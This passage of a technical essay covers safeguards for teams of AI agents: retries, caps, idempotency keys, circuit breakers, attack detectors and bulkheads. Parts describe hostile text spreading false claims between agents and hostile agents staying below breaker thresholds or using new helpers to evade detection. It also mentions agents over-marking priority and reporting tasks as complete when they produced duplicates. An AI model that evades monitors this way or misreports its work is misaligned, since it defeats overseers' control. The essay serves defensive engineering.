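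Google's engineers also let only the layer directly above an overloaded service retry. If its retries fail, that layer returns an "overloaded; don't retry" error, and the layers above it don't retry. A team of agents needs software to enforce this rule, since a model can read the error and try again anyway, as Gumaan's small model sometimes did even when instructed not to repeat failed calls.

Even a refused request costs the service something, and a service can become overloaded just by refusing requests. Client-side throttling deals with this by having the client drop some of its own requests before they reach the network. Each client at Google counts its requests over the last two minutes and how many of them the service accepted. It then drops each new request with probability

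max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1)).

K is normally 2. If a client made 1,000 requests and the service accepted 300, the client drops 40% of new requests. That leaves about 600 to send, of which the service accepts 300 and refuses 300. With K at 1.1, the client would drop 67% and the service would refuse only about 30. Google generally prefers the higher value because the extra requests let clients detect changes in the service's condition sooner.

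This method needs no central controller, but according to the chapter it may not suit clients that send requests only occasionally, because they have little recent information about the service. Many individual agents are clients of this kind, which is another reason to throttle at a shared gateway.

### Deadlines and priorities

Retries and queues also waste capacity on answers nobody is waiting for any more. Engineers can prevent much of this by passing a deadline down the chain of calls. Suppose a coordinating agent will wait 60 seconds for a production plan, and the planning agent spends 40 seconds working before it calls a database. The planning agent's software sends the database a 20-second deadline with the query. If the query normally takes 30 seconds, the database can reject it immediately. With a separate 60-second timeout at each layer, the database would run the query and return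 the result to the planning agent after the coordinating agent had stopped waiting.

A shared deadline also limits retries at every layer, because no layer can start an attempt after it passes. For agents, the deadline has to cover the model's thinking time and any helpers the agent starts. A helper given a new 60-second limit could keep running after the task that needed it has ended.

Load shedding means refusing some requests when a service still receives more work than it can do. Google's software gives each request one of four priority levels, from "critical plus", for those whose failure would seriously affect users, down to "sheddable", for work that can sometimes go undone. When a customer exceeds its quota, the service refuses requests at one level only if it is already refusing everything at lower levels.

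Suppose a model service can handle 100 calls a minute and receives 140, with 20 at the highest level of importance, 50 at the second, 40 at the third and 30 at the lowest. It refuses all 30 calls at the lowest level and 10 at the third, and completes the rest. If it refused calls at random, about 20 of the 70 calls at the top two levels would fail.

Each request normally passes its priority level on to any further requests it causes, so work done for a low-priority task stays low-priority several layers down. A helper agent should likewise inherit the priority of the task it serves. The software that accepts the task must set the priority, not the agents, because an agent might mark all its work as critical. Hostile text could also persuade it to do so, much as agents were persuaded to adopt false claims that Xie and colleagues presented as urgent security fixes.

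An overloaded system of agents may drop reviews and fact-checks because they can look like optional background work, just as the number of errors is rising. Degraded answers, which the O'Reilly chapter suggests as an alternative to refusing work, can also turn an overload into a silent failure. For example, a search service might search only part of its index or use a slightly outdated local copy. A person may tolerate this, but an agent that receives last week's stock levels without a label will plan as if they were current.

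### Caps on agents

Developers can apply the same controls to agents' actions as well as to the services agents call, but capping any one quantity leaves something else unlimited.

| Cap | What it limits | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Steps an agent takes | The length and cost of each step |
| Tokens | Text the model processes | Cheap calls with serious effects, such as payments |
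| Spending | The total bill | Load on services that charge nothing |
| Messages | Traffic between agents | Influence through shared files |
| New agents | The size of the team | Work done by each member |

Most agent frameworks provide some of these caps. LangChain limits iterations, and OpenAI's toolkit for building agents stops a run with an error when the run exceeds its maximum number of turns. But a cap works only if it covers the whole feedback path. An agent limited to 20 turns per run can still take 1,000 if an evaluator starts 50 runs. The counter must sit outside the outermost loop and not reset when a new run begins.

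Hou and colleagues found a smaller version of this mistake in a project called bisheng. Its code calls a model, runs any web searches in the model's response, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. The code's command for leaving a loop exits only the inner loop, which runs the searches. The outer loop, which makes the expensive model calls, ends only when the model stops calling tools.

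Per-agent caps have a similar gap when agents can start other agents. A team of N agents with c turns each can take up to cN turns, so the total is limited only if N is limited. With 20 turns each, the stuck agent from the earlier example and its 120 helpers can take up to 2,420 turns. A fifth round of delegation would raise that maximum to 7,280.

One solution is to limit the depth of delegation. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent whose main agent has a tool for starting subagents. Each subagent runs the same program as the main agent but can use only the tools on a permitted list. If a developer leaves the tool for starting subagents off that list, subagents can't start their own, so delegation stops at one level.

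Another solution is a single budget for the task, which an agent must divide among its helpers. If an agent with 100 turns uses 10 and gives 30 to each of three helpers, it has none left, and any helpers those three start must share their parent's 30. The total can't exceed 100 however large the team becomes. If the helpers instead draw on one shared pool, the total is still capped, but one stuck helper can use up the turns the others need.

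A cap also needs a rule for what happens when an agent reaches it, so that the coordinator does not give the task to a new agent with a new allowance. The first agent may have stopped partway through the task, for example after ordering materials but before booking shipping.

### Retrying a payment

Suppose the procurement agent pays a supplier and the call times out. The payment may have failed, it may have gone through but the confirmation was lost, or it may still be in progress. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. Retrying is correct in the first case but pays the supplier twice in the other two.

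An idempotency key makes it safe to retry without knowing which case applies. The caller attaches a unique identifier to the payment and sends it again with every retry. The payment service carries out the payment at most once for each key and returns the original result if the key is sent again. If an agent changes the order before retrying, the service can detect that the details differ from those first sent with the key and reject the call, as the payment company Stripe does.

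Many services don't accept idempotency keys, but an agent can instead check whether an action happened before retrying it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested software that combines these checks with keys. A small Google model activated customer accounts and recorded invoices in a simulator that introduced timeouts, delayed updates and partial failures. At the highest fault level, the software reduced the share of runs with duplicate effects from 72% to 20% for accounts and from 76% to 20% for invoices.

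The comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because the baseline agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Each combination of method, task and fault level also had only 25 runs, and some differences at lower fault levels were not statistically significant. In a separate test, agents that checked but never retried did about as well as those that checked and then retried. They completed about 80% of tasks, compared with 72%, and produced duplicates in 20% of runs, compared with 28%.

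Checking whether a request ran before resending it can't prevent duplicates if the first request is still on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) gives a short proof. If the original request never ran, an agent that always finishes the task must eventually send it again. If the original is merely slow, the agent has the same evidence up to that point, so it also resends the request, and the action happens twice when the original arrives. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

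Li measured how often agents duplicate an action in nearly 26,000 simulated episodes with nine models. When only the confirmation was lost, six of the most capable models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked first. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of episodes, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. The agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, so the failure is usually silent.

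Li also tested the automatic retries that many software libraries provide, with up to three retries and exponential backoff. These retries reduced the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. A developer who adds standard backoff to protect a service from overload can therefore make duplicate payments more common, unless the payments carry keys.

Attaching keys worked much better than waiting. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited up to an hour before checking got 84% of episodes right and took an average of 50 simulated minutes. Software that attached keys got 94% right and took a minute and a half. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. Duplicates occurred only when the first attempt had no key or the retry used a new one.

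Agents also produced fewer duplicates when they could not check at all (13%, against about 30% for actions they could check but not safely repeat). In most cases where they could not check, they asked a human operator instead of relying on a check that could be out of date. The simulated operator always knew the truth, which a real one might not.

Even when a key is available, an agent may not use the right one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave three OpenAI models a timed-out request, its original key and a full explanation of how keys work. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the correct one in only 10 of 40. When the same invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", Luna reused the correct one in 39 of 40. The other two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, reused the correct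 key every time.

The test covered only four invented software tasks, with the models' reasoning switched off, so the exact numbers may not carry over to working agents. But the results support Li's suggestion that the surrounding software should assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies. The software should also create the key before the first attempt, because a key added only on the retry cannot protect a first request sent without one.

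### Whether a rate limit stops a false claim

The controls so far deal with load and repeated actions. A rate limit on messages between agents also gives them fewer chances to spread a false claim, such as the forecast of 105,000 units, but it may give them fewer chances to correct it too.

The growth condition βρ > δ counts time in rounds of messages, so it has to be rewritten in hours. Let each link carry m messages an hour. Early on, each agent that holds the claim passes it to about βρm others an hour. Correction can happen in two ways. Some of it depends on messages, as when a reviewer replies that the number is wrong, and this removes the claim at a rate of δm an hour. The rest runs on the clock, as when software restarts every agent from clean data at fixed times or a person checks the agents each afternoon. Call the rate of this second kind γ. The claim spreads when

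βρm > δm + γ.

Dividing by m gives

βρ > δ + γ/m.

If all correction travels by message, γ is zero and m drops out, so the condition is again βρ > δ, whatever the rate limit. Cutting the traffic to a tenth makes the claim spread ten times more slowly, but it slows correction equally. A team that needs 20 rounds of messages to finish its task will finish later with the same errors.

If some correction is clock-based, lowering m raises γ/m, and a strict enough limit can stop the growth. The table uses the six-agent mesh's rates (β = 0.37, δ = 0.025 and ρ = 5) and assumes that the clock-based check clears each agent once an hour on average.

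| Messages per link per hour | New adoptions per holder per hour | Corrections per hour, by message only | Corrections per hour, with the hourly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 111 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 11.1 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

Correction outpaces spread only in the last row, and only with the hourly check. The tipping point is γ/(βρ − δ), or about 0.55 messages an hour on each link, one every 110 minutes. Few teams of agents could do useful work at that speed. Checking more often raises the tipping point in proportion, so clearing the agents every minute would allow about 33 messages an hour.

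This calculation assumes that agents send messages at scattered times, so a check can reach an agent before it passes the claim on. It also uses the values of β and δ from the codeword experiments. The tipping point depends on those values, but m cancels regardless of them.

Even when a limit leaves the growth condition unchanged, it gives people more time to notice the error and correct it, because the limit on messages does not slow their intervention. Developers could also let corrections bypass the limit. If ordinary messages travel at m an hour and corrections at a higher rate c, the growth condition becomes βρm > δc, and lowering m helps again. The software would then have to recognise genuine corrections, and attackers would have a good reason to label false claims as corrections.

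## Software circuit breakers and the signals that trip them

A circuit breaker lets traffic pass normally over a link until calls start to fail, then blocks all of it. This makes it more selective than a rate limit, which slows good and bad messages alike. Its designer has to decide what counts as a failure and how many failures should trip it, and both decisions are harder for agents than for ordinary services.

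### Closed, open and half-open

A software circuit breaker is a small program between a caller and the service it calls. The names of its three states come from electrical switches, so traffic flows when the breaker is closed.

- When the breaker is closed, it passes every call to the service and counts failures. If the count reaches a threshold, the breaker trips, which means that it opens.
- When it is open, it immediately returns an error to every caller without contacting the service. After a set time, it becomes half-open.
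- When it is half-open, it lets a trial call through. A success closes the breaker and clears the count, while a failure opens it again and restarts the wait.

The pattern that Nygard popularised leaves the details to the developer. In *Circuit Breaker*, Fowler describes a breaker that trips after five timeouts and resets the count after any success. He suggests that different faults could have different thresholds, such as ten for timeouts but three for failed connections, and that some errors should not count at all. For instance, a supplier's ordering service is working properly when it rejects an order with an invalid account number.

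While a breaker is open, callers don't have to wait for a timeout and an overloaded service has time to clear its backlog, but the callers need a fallback. Fowler's examples include queuing a credit card authorisation for later and showing slightly stale data. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* suggests returning a default value that makes sense to the application.

Fallbacks need more care with agents. If the planning agent receives an empty reply instead of a forecast, it may make one up. It is safer to tell the agent that the forecast is unavailable and that it should keep the current production schedule. The agent may also look for another way to get a forecast, so the breaker has to cover every tool that leads to the same service.

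The trial call is less informative with agents too. A server that is down fails every trial, but an agent that gets half its answers wrong passes a single trial half the time. With 30 seconds between trials, the breaker would close after about a minute on average, even though the agent was still faulty. Requiring three successes in a row cuts the chance of passing to one in eight. The trial should also be a task with a known answer and no side effects, because testing the procurement agent with a real order could produce another wrong order.

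Waiting does not fix every fault. An overloaded server often recovers if callers leave it alone, but an agent with a false forecast in its context will still have it 30 seconds later. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) similarly argues that breakers work for temporary infrastructure faults but do not distinguish a timeout from outdated context or a malformed tool call, so the response may not address the cause. When waiting will not fix the fault, a person or program has to repair it before the trial call.

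### How many failures should trip a breaker

Suppose a breaker examines calls in separate windows of 20 and trips if 5 or more of them fail. Even a healthy link has some failures, say 5% of calls. If calls fail independently with probability p, the chance that a window trips the breaker is

P(trip) = Σ C(20, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 5 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k calls out of 20. At the normal failure rate of 5%, this is about 0.0026. At a failure rate of 50%, it is about 0.994.

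This detector rarely errs on a single window, but it runs often enough to produce many false trips, in which a breaker opens without a fault that warrants it. A system with 100 links and 120 windows an hour on each has 12,000 windows an hour, which produce about 31 false trips. If one link a day develops a real fault, staff would see roughly 740 false trips for each genuine one. Raising the threshold greatly reduces the number of false trips, as the following table shows.

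| Failures needed in 20 calls | False trips an hour across 100 links | Chance that a window trips at 20% failures | Chance that a window trips at 50% failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 37% | 99% |
| 6 | 4.0 | 20% | 98% |
| 7 | 0.4 | 9% | 94% |
| 8 | 0.03 | 3% | 87% |

A threshold of seven looks suitable for catching a link that fails half the time, but it would take nearly six minutes on average to trip on a link that fails 20% of the time, four times the normal rate. Fowler's rule of five failures in a row leans further toward avoiding false trips at the expense of quick detection. At the normal 5% failure rate, it trips about once in 3.4 million calls, or every 14 hours in this system, but it needs 62 calls on average to trip on a link that fails half the time.

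These figures are somewhat optimistic. Failures tend to cluster, so a brief network fault can fill one window with errors. Many real breakers also reassess a rolling window after each call, which gives them more chances to trip.

Standard circuit breaker settings are meant for heavy traffic. According to *Circuit Breaker: Hystrix Clients*, a guide to Netflix's Hystrix library, a breaker opens by default if there are at least 20 requests in 10 seconds and more than half of them fail. Apache Camel's *Resilience4j Configuration* gives a default window of 100 calls for the Resilience4j library. An agent that sends six messages an hour would need more than three hours to send 20 messages and almost 17 hours to send 100.

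Shortening the window is also risky. *Run-time Failure Detection via Non-intrusive Event Analysis* (2023) tested different window lengths in a failure detector for OpenStack, a cloud management platform. With a 5-second window, the detector had a false positive rate of 100%. Its detection of real failures stopped improving at 20 seconds, while longer windows continued to add delay. The recommended setting was 35 seconds, or possibly 20.

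Engineers often discover during an outage that their circuit breaker settings are wrong. Napkin Math, a newsletter on software performance, says that the library Shopify uses has at least five relevant parameters and that reasonable-looking defaults tend to prove inadequate the next time something fails.

### When only part of a service has failed

A well-tuned breaker can still make an outage worse. *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022) describes a database that splits customer records across three machines by first letter of name: A to H, I to R and S to Z. A convention for people called Aaron overloads the first machine, so calls about Aaron fail while calls about Jane and Tracy still succeed. If the breaker responds by blocking all calls to the database, Jane and Tracy lose service too.

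A breaker on the whole database handles this badly, because tripping cuts Jane and Tracy off from a service that was working for them, and staying closed does nothing for Aaron. Suppose each machine receives a third of the calls and the first one fails completely. The overall failure rate is then 33%, and a breaker with a threshold of 5 failures in 20 calls trips in about 85% of windows. Each trip widens the failure from a third of requests to all of them. Brooker points out that engineers divide large systems into parts so that one part can fail alone, and a breaker can defeat that purpose.

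Agents too can fail at some tasks and not others, because their abilities are uneven. The forecasting agent that misreads bar charts may read tables well. A breaker on the whole agent would stop both kinds of work.

The usual response is to use finer-grained breakers, such as one for chart reading and another for tables. *Method Overloading the Circuit* (Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues, 2022) examines how to do this at DoorDash, a delivery company with more than 500 internal services. A bug in one type of order had once broken cancellation for every type. The paper works through a simplified case in which only takeout cancellations fail. If takeout and delivery orders share the function that contacts the faulty service, a breaker on that function stops cancellations for both.

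Two proposed remedies are a path-sensitive breaker, which keeps separate counts for calls that arrive by different routes through the software, and a context-sensitive breaker, which also uses the details of each request. The first requires every service to pass along a record of the route. The second takes more work because someone has to decide which details matter. In this example, the type of order probably matters and the customer's identity probably doesn't, but nobody can be sure before the bug appears.

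In Xie and colleagues' defence for teams of agents, a breaker can block a single claim. If an agent keeps resubmitting a claim that the software has rejected, the software eventually removes the claim and sends the rest of the message.

Narrower breakers also collect evidence more slowly. If a developer replaces one breaker with ten, each for a different kind of task, and traffic divides evenly, each breaker takes five minutes instead of 30 seconds to record 20 calls. Every real fault therefore takes ten times as long to detect. The total number of false trips stays about the same because the number of calls has not changed, and each trip stops less work.

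Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, simulated 100 clients calling one service, each with its own breaker that blocked only retries. The breakers began to trip at about half the failure rate Brooker expected, because each client estimated the rate from its own small sample. Spreading the same traffic over more clients made the breakers trip even more readily. Pooling the clients' success and failure counts would help, but the clients would have to find and communicate with one another. Agents that call services through a shared gateway could pool counts more easily, as long as the gateway still separates the different kinds of call.

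### Signals that an agent has gone wrong

The failures discussed so far have been timeouts and errors, which software can easily count, but the forecast of 105,000 units arrives as a successful response. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examined 150 reports of failures in AI systems with several components and found that 51% involved silent failures. These took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. To stop silent failures, a breaker needs a signal about what an agent's output means or how the agent behaves. The main candidate signals differ in how soon they respond and in the kinds of errors they produce.

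| Signal | Delay | What it misses | What trips it falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Seconds on a busy link, hours on a quiet one | Wrong answers in the right format | Brief network faults, callers' own bad requests |
| Repeated identical calls | A few calls | Loops in which the wording changes | Repeated checks on a slow job |
| Spending | Until the bill exceeds its normal range | Cheap mistakes | Large but legitimate tasks |
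| Quality scores | One message plus the time to check it | Errors that the checker also believes | Unusual but correct answers |
| Disagreement between agents | The time to get a second answer | Errors that the agents share | Questions with several good answers |

Repeated calls are the easiest behavioural signal to detect. The software in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) adds a reminder to the context after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failing calls. A different call resets the count, so an agent that alternates between two failing calls would never trip the breaker. OpenDev, the coding agent that Bui describes, looks for repeats among the last 20 calls, which also catches alternation.

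Repetition can be useful, as when an agent checks every minute whether a file has arrived. The call is the same each time, but the result eventually changes. *DeLoop* (2026) therefore counts a step as a repeat only if both the call and its result match an earlier step. In one of its examples, an agent counting clusters of servers searches three times for an unvisited server and gets the same coordinates each time because it never marks the server as visited. Comparing results would still flag an agent waiting for a late file, and it would miss the planning and procurement agents that keep asking each other for confirmation in slightly different words.

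Spending rises in both kinds of loop, whatever the wording, but a breaker set at three times the normal cost of a task can't trip until the agent has spent that much. It would also miss the false forecast, which costs no more to produce than a correct one.

A second check can reduce false trips. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) first uses a rule that needs little computation to flag a coding agent that may be stuck. A language model then reads a digest that includes the agent's last 24 steps and how long the run has lasted compared with similar tasks. The model is instructed to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress. If such a model wrongly confirmed one in ten of the 31 false trips an hour in the earlier example, about three an hour would remain. The digest includes error messages and the names of edited files but not the files' contents, so the model can recognise a stuck agent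 but can't tell whether a finished answer is right.

Quality scores address that question directly, but a checker may have little more information than the agent it checks. *OrchestraBench* (2026) tested pipelines of different lengths with hidden failures, using Claude models. With ordinary methods of assigning work, a failure spread to an average of 0.9 further steps in a three-step pipeline and 4.6 in a seven-step one. When a language model did the routing, the seven-step figure fell to 0.83. A follow-up test showed that most of this improvement came from a trusted signal that the experimenters supplied about the state of earlier steps, so the experiment did not show that the router could find the failures by itself.

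A breaker can trip when two agents give different answers to the same question, which requires no separate checker. This signal fails when both agents run on the same model and misread the same chart. It also weakens as an error spreads, because once the procurement and planning agents have adopted the false forecast, they agree with the forecasting agent and the breaker would not trip.

### Measuring influence between agents

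Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, treat growing alignment between agents as a warning sign. After each turn, their detector estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict what another does next, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It does this for messages, shared memory, tools and actions, then combines the estimates into a table of influence, similar to the table of links used to calculate ρ.

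From this table, the detector computes the two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence in the team. The quantity it watches is the gap

g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁.

In harmless runs, one pattern dominated and the gap stayed wide. After attacks, the gap shrank by 59% to 85%, depending on the type of attack. The detector flags suspicious activity when total influence grows, λ₁ rises and the gap shrinks in the same turn. It raises the alarm immediately if influence has also shifted abruptly or spread over several channels, provided a strong enough path runs through the team.

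Otherwise it watches for about 1/g turns, where g is the gap, so a gap of 0.25 means four turns. It raises the alarm if the suspicious pattern is present in at least half of those turns and there is at least one abrupt shift or spread across channels. The extra time lets it ignore brief bursts of normal activity but delays the alarm.

The following table gives results from teams built with AutoGen. The second column shows the share of attacks each detector caught when its threshold was set so that 5% of harmless runs raised an alarm.

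| Detector | Attacks caught at 5% false positives | Attacks caught within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2, which filters single messages | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Language model judging one turn | 41.2% | 21.5% |
| Language model judging the last 5 turns | 52.8% | 33.6% |
| Language model judging the last 10 turns | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| Language model judging the full record afterwards | 71.3% | Not applicable |
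| BlindGuard, which looks for unusual agents in the network | 64.5% | 52.1% |
| CASPIAN | 86.8% | 79.2% |

The language model judges improved on both measures when they were given more turns, presumably because many of the attacks looked harmless one message at a time. By contrast, a longer window usually makes a breaker that counts errors trip later.

The winning detector's developers made the comparison, and it covers deliberate attacks, so it may not predict how well these methods catch honest mistakes. A 5% false positive rate is high for a device that cuts agents off. A company with 1,000 harmless runs a day would have 50 false trips. If it also had one attack a day, attacks would cause fewer than 2% of trips, even with the best detector in the table.

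*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests signals for much larger groups of agents. In a future economy of agents, breakers could respond to a sudden rise in transactions, a group taking over a resource, or the rapid creation of new tools. They could first raise transaction costs or impose rate limits for the agents involved. The paper does not test any of these signals, and growth in trade or new tools could just as well mean that the economy is healthy.

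### Whether the breaker opens in time

An alarm within five turns may still be late, since an error in the meshes that Xie and colleagues tested reached every agent within three message steps. The delay that matters is the number of bad messages that get through before the breaker opens. If each has probability β of infecting its reader, the chance that at least one of k messages succeeds is

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

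With the mesh value of β = 0.37, a breaker that opens after five bad messages on a link lets the error across 90% of the time, and one that opens after two lets it across 60% of the time. In a chain, where the fitted β was 0.92, the first bad message usually carries the error across.

The detector will miss some bad messages, which adds to the delay. If it detects 60% of bad messages, a breaker that needs five detections opens after about eight on average.

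A breaker can trip sooner if it counts all of an agent's messages together instead of counting each link separately. In the six-agent mesh, an agent with a false claim sends one message to each of the other five agents every round. A breaker on a single link would need five rounds to count five bad messages, but the claim reaches nearly five of the six agents on average after two rounds. A breaker that pools the counts could cut the agent off after the first round. By then, about two other agents on average would hold the claim, and the counts for those agents would still be at zero.

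*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) notes that cancelling a faulty agent misses the agents that have already used its output. Any breaker that acts only on the source of a fault has this weakness. If the breaker on the forecasting agent opens after the procurement agent has read the forecast, the rush orders still go out.

Lowering the threshold to one bad message would prevent much of this, but it would cause too many false trips. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of good messages, the breaker would trip in 64% of windows of 20 good messages. A single flag is weak evidence, so it makes more sense to hold the suspect message for checking than to cut the whole link. Breakers are better suited to persistent faults, such as a stuck agent or a model that has started giving bad answers to most requests.

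### A test with 23 injected faults

The most direct measurements of breakers in AI systems come from Paul and Nandy. They collected 97 incident reports from open-source projects such as LangChain and AutoGen and 53 from unnamed companies. Every incident involved at least two AI components, had a documented cause, and either affected users or led to an engineer being called in. Paul and Nandy sorted the causes into 23 types, ranging from outdated search indexes to agents that received no work under heavy load.

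Ten of the incidents were timeouts that spread. In eight of these, one slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60% to 80% within minutes. In another incident, a retry loop ran up $2,400 in model calls over a weekend after a tool returned a malformed response. The retry code did not increase the wait between attempts or classify the response as an error that it should not retry.

Paul and Nandy then built a test system with six components. One routed queries, two found and ranked documents, one wrote the answer with a language model, one ran tools, and one coordinated the rest. They injected one fault of each type, such as a changed search index or a tool that gradually slowed down. They tested each fault 100 times with each protective device and 100 times without it.

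One circuit breaker opened after 5 failures in 30 seconds and stayed open for 30 seconds, sending a structured fallback answer to the components that depended on the faulty one. It reduced the average number of components reached by a failure from 3.8 to 0.4 and added less than 2 milliseconds to a normal request. Separating the components' memory, network connections and rate limits reduced the share of simultaneous requests affected by a fault from 78% to 28%.

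Quality checks between components caught 73% of silent failures and typically added 120 milliseconds per request. Systems with at least three of the devices recovered in an average of 8.4 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring.

A breaker with these settings would have slowed the $2,400 loop but not ended it. One trial call every 30 seconds is still 5,760 calls over 48 hours. If the breaker doubled its wait after each failed trial, up to an hour, it would allow just over 50 calls in the same period. Microsoft recommends lengthening the wait this way.

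The large reductions are encouraging, but they come from a single test system in which only one of six parts used a language model to write text. The results may not hold for a team in which every member does. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the company incidents came from a small number of organisations, that they ran no tests in live systems, and that basic monitoring is a weak baseline. Retries with backoff are already common, and the experiments do not show how much a breaker adds to them.

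The 89% reduction in average spread presumably covers only faults that breakers can detect. Paul and Nandy write that no single device addressed more than 40% of the types of failure, and breakers could hardly have reduced the average spread over all 23 faults by 89% if they had left most of them unaffected. Paul and Nandy also recommend that breakers monitor the quality of answers as well as error codes, but they do not compare the two kinds of signal. They also do not report how often their breakers tripped when nothing was wrong, which matters a great deal on a system with many links.

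### Hostile agents

All the calculations above assume that faults occur by chance. A hostile agent that knows the threshold can stay below it. If a breaker trips at 5 bad messages in 20, the agent can send 4 bad ones and 16 good ones in every window. At the mesh value of β, four bad messages infect a reader 84% of the time, and eight over two windows do so 98% of the time. The agent can also word each message more persuasively, so it may need only one.

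Lowering the threshold makes it easier for a hostile agent to mount a different attack, causing an honest agent to fail repeatedly until the breaker cuts it off. This can happen even without an attacker. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a program that crawled DoorDash's site and sent malformed requests. One internal service correctly rejected them, but another turned the rejections into general server errors. A breaker further along counted those errors and opened, causing an outage for other users.

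Part of the remedy is to count each failure against the agent that caused it. If the procurement agent fails only when one agent calls it, the breaker should cut off that caller and leave the others connected. This requires identities that agents can't easily fake or replace. Otherwise, a hostile agent could keep calling through new helpers, each of whose failure count starts at zero.

Requiring reports from several agents before a breaker disconnects another agent also helps. With a minimum of two, a single hostile agent can't get another disconnected just by reporting it. But a compromised agent that sends bad messages to only one reader at a time would stay connected for longer, because no second reader has anything to report.

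## Bulkheads: separate resources, permissions and channels

A bulkhead limits what each agent can use up or reach, even when nobody has noticed a fault. Software designers can divide computing capacity, permissions, network access and information, much as walls divide a ship's hull. A circuit breaker acts only after a fault has produced a signal, so a hostile agent that stays below the threshold can keep operating.

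### Separate pools

Programs that call other services usually keep a limited pool of network connections, or of threads, each of which handles one piece of work at a time. A call takes a connection from the pool and returns it when the answer arrives.

Suppose the manufacturer's agents make all their calls through a gateway with 40 connections. The logistics agent receives one call a second and normally answers in two seconds, so its callers occupy about two connections. If it slowed to ten minutes per answer, its callers would need 600 connections and would fill the pool within 40 seconds. Calls to the forecasting agent would then fail too, even though that agent was working normally. A bulkhead might limit calls to the logistics agent to 5 connections. The gateway would then immediately refuse a sixth simultaneous call, and the other 35 connections would stay free for calls to other agents.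 Netflix's Hystrix library combined circuit breakers with separate pools like this, one for each service that a program called. Quotas do the same for a model service. If each team has its own allowance of tokens per minute, a team whose agent is stuck in a loop uses up only that team's allowance.

The drawback of separate pools is that one team can't use another's spare capacity. Suppose four teams each have an average of five model calls in progress, with calls arriving at random. A team with its own pool needs 11 slots to run short less than 1% of the time, so the four teams need 44. If they share one pool, 31 slots are enough. Separate pools therefore require about 42% more capacity, most of which sits idle most of the time. In return, a stuck team can occupy only 11 slots instead of all 31.

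Sharing saves many slots only if the teams are busy at different times. If all four respond to the same events, separate pools need only slightly more slots than a shared one. A compromise is to reserve six slots for each team and let them share ten more. A stuck team could then hold up to 16 of the 34 slots, but each of the others would still have six, slightly more than its average use.

### Cells

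AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) describes a larger compartment called a cell, which is a copy of the whole service with everything it needs to run independently. A router assigns each customer to a cell, usually by a fixed property such as the customer's ID. With ten equally busy cells, a failure in one leaves 90% of requests unaffected. Cells don't necessarily require more machines, since 30 servers can be divided into ten cells of three. Engineers can also install an update in one cell first and reverse it if that cell starts to fail.

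Ten cells have ten times as many failures as one undivided service, each a tenth of the size, so dividing a service does not by itself reduce the average amount of failure. AWS argues that cells fail less often and recover faster, because engineers can test a small cell up to its limits and have fewer machines to examine when it breaks. This is plausible, although its guide gives no measurements. AWS also asks designers whether they would prefer all customers to see 5% of requests fail or 5% of customers to lose service completely. For a company whose agents pay suppliers, a complete outage at one branch is probably easier to deal with than one wrong payment in twenty at every branch.

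With smaller cells, each failure affects less of the system, but more capacity sits idle and staff have more copies to manage. Each cell must also be large enough for the biggest customer it serves. Calls between cells can quickly cancel the benefit, because a slow cell can then delay the cells that call it. The router is another weak point because every cell depends on it, and AWS advises designers to keep it as simple as possible.

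In a team of agents, a coordinating agent often does the router's job. It reads the text of every task, so hostile text in one task could affect how it assigns the next. A short program that assigns tasks by customer number is simpler and avoids this risk because it doesn't read the text.

### Shuffle sharding

Separate cells don't protect customers from others in the same cell. Suppose a service has eight identical workers, and one client sends a request that triggers a bug that crashes whichever worker receives it. The client's software retries on one worker after another until all eight are down. AWS's *Shuffle Sharding* calls this a "poison request" and notes that a rate limit doesn't help, because one copy per worker is enough to crash them all.

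If the designer divides the workers into four fixed pairs and assigns each client to one, the bad client disables its own pair and a quarter of all clients lose service. Shuffle sharding, as AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes it, lets clients have any two of the eight workers. The number of possible pairs is

C(8, 2) = (8 × 7) / 2 = 28.

The bad client still ruins two workers, but only clients with exactly the same pair lose both. If clients are spread evenly over the pairs, that is 1/28 of them, or 3.6%. (The earlier AWS article gives 56 pairs because it counts each one twice.)

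However, more clients notice the failure. Of the 28 pairs, 12 include exactly one of the failed workers, so 43% of clients lose half their service and need software that tries the other worker. Each of the six surviving workers then carries about 29% more load. Without that much spare capacity, they could become overloaded and set off a retry storm. With fixed pairs, the other six workers would take on no extra load.

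The advantage also shrinks as more workers fail. When k workers are down, the share of clients who lose both their workers is C(k, 2)/28. The table compares this share with the loss of whole fixed pairs.

| Workers down | Clients cut off, fixed pairs | Clients cut off, shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 3.6% |
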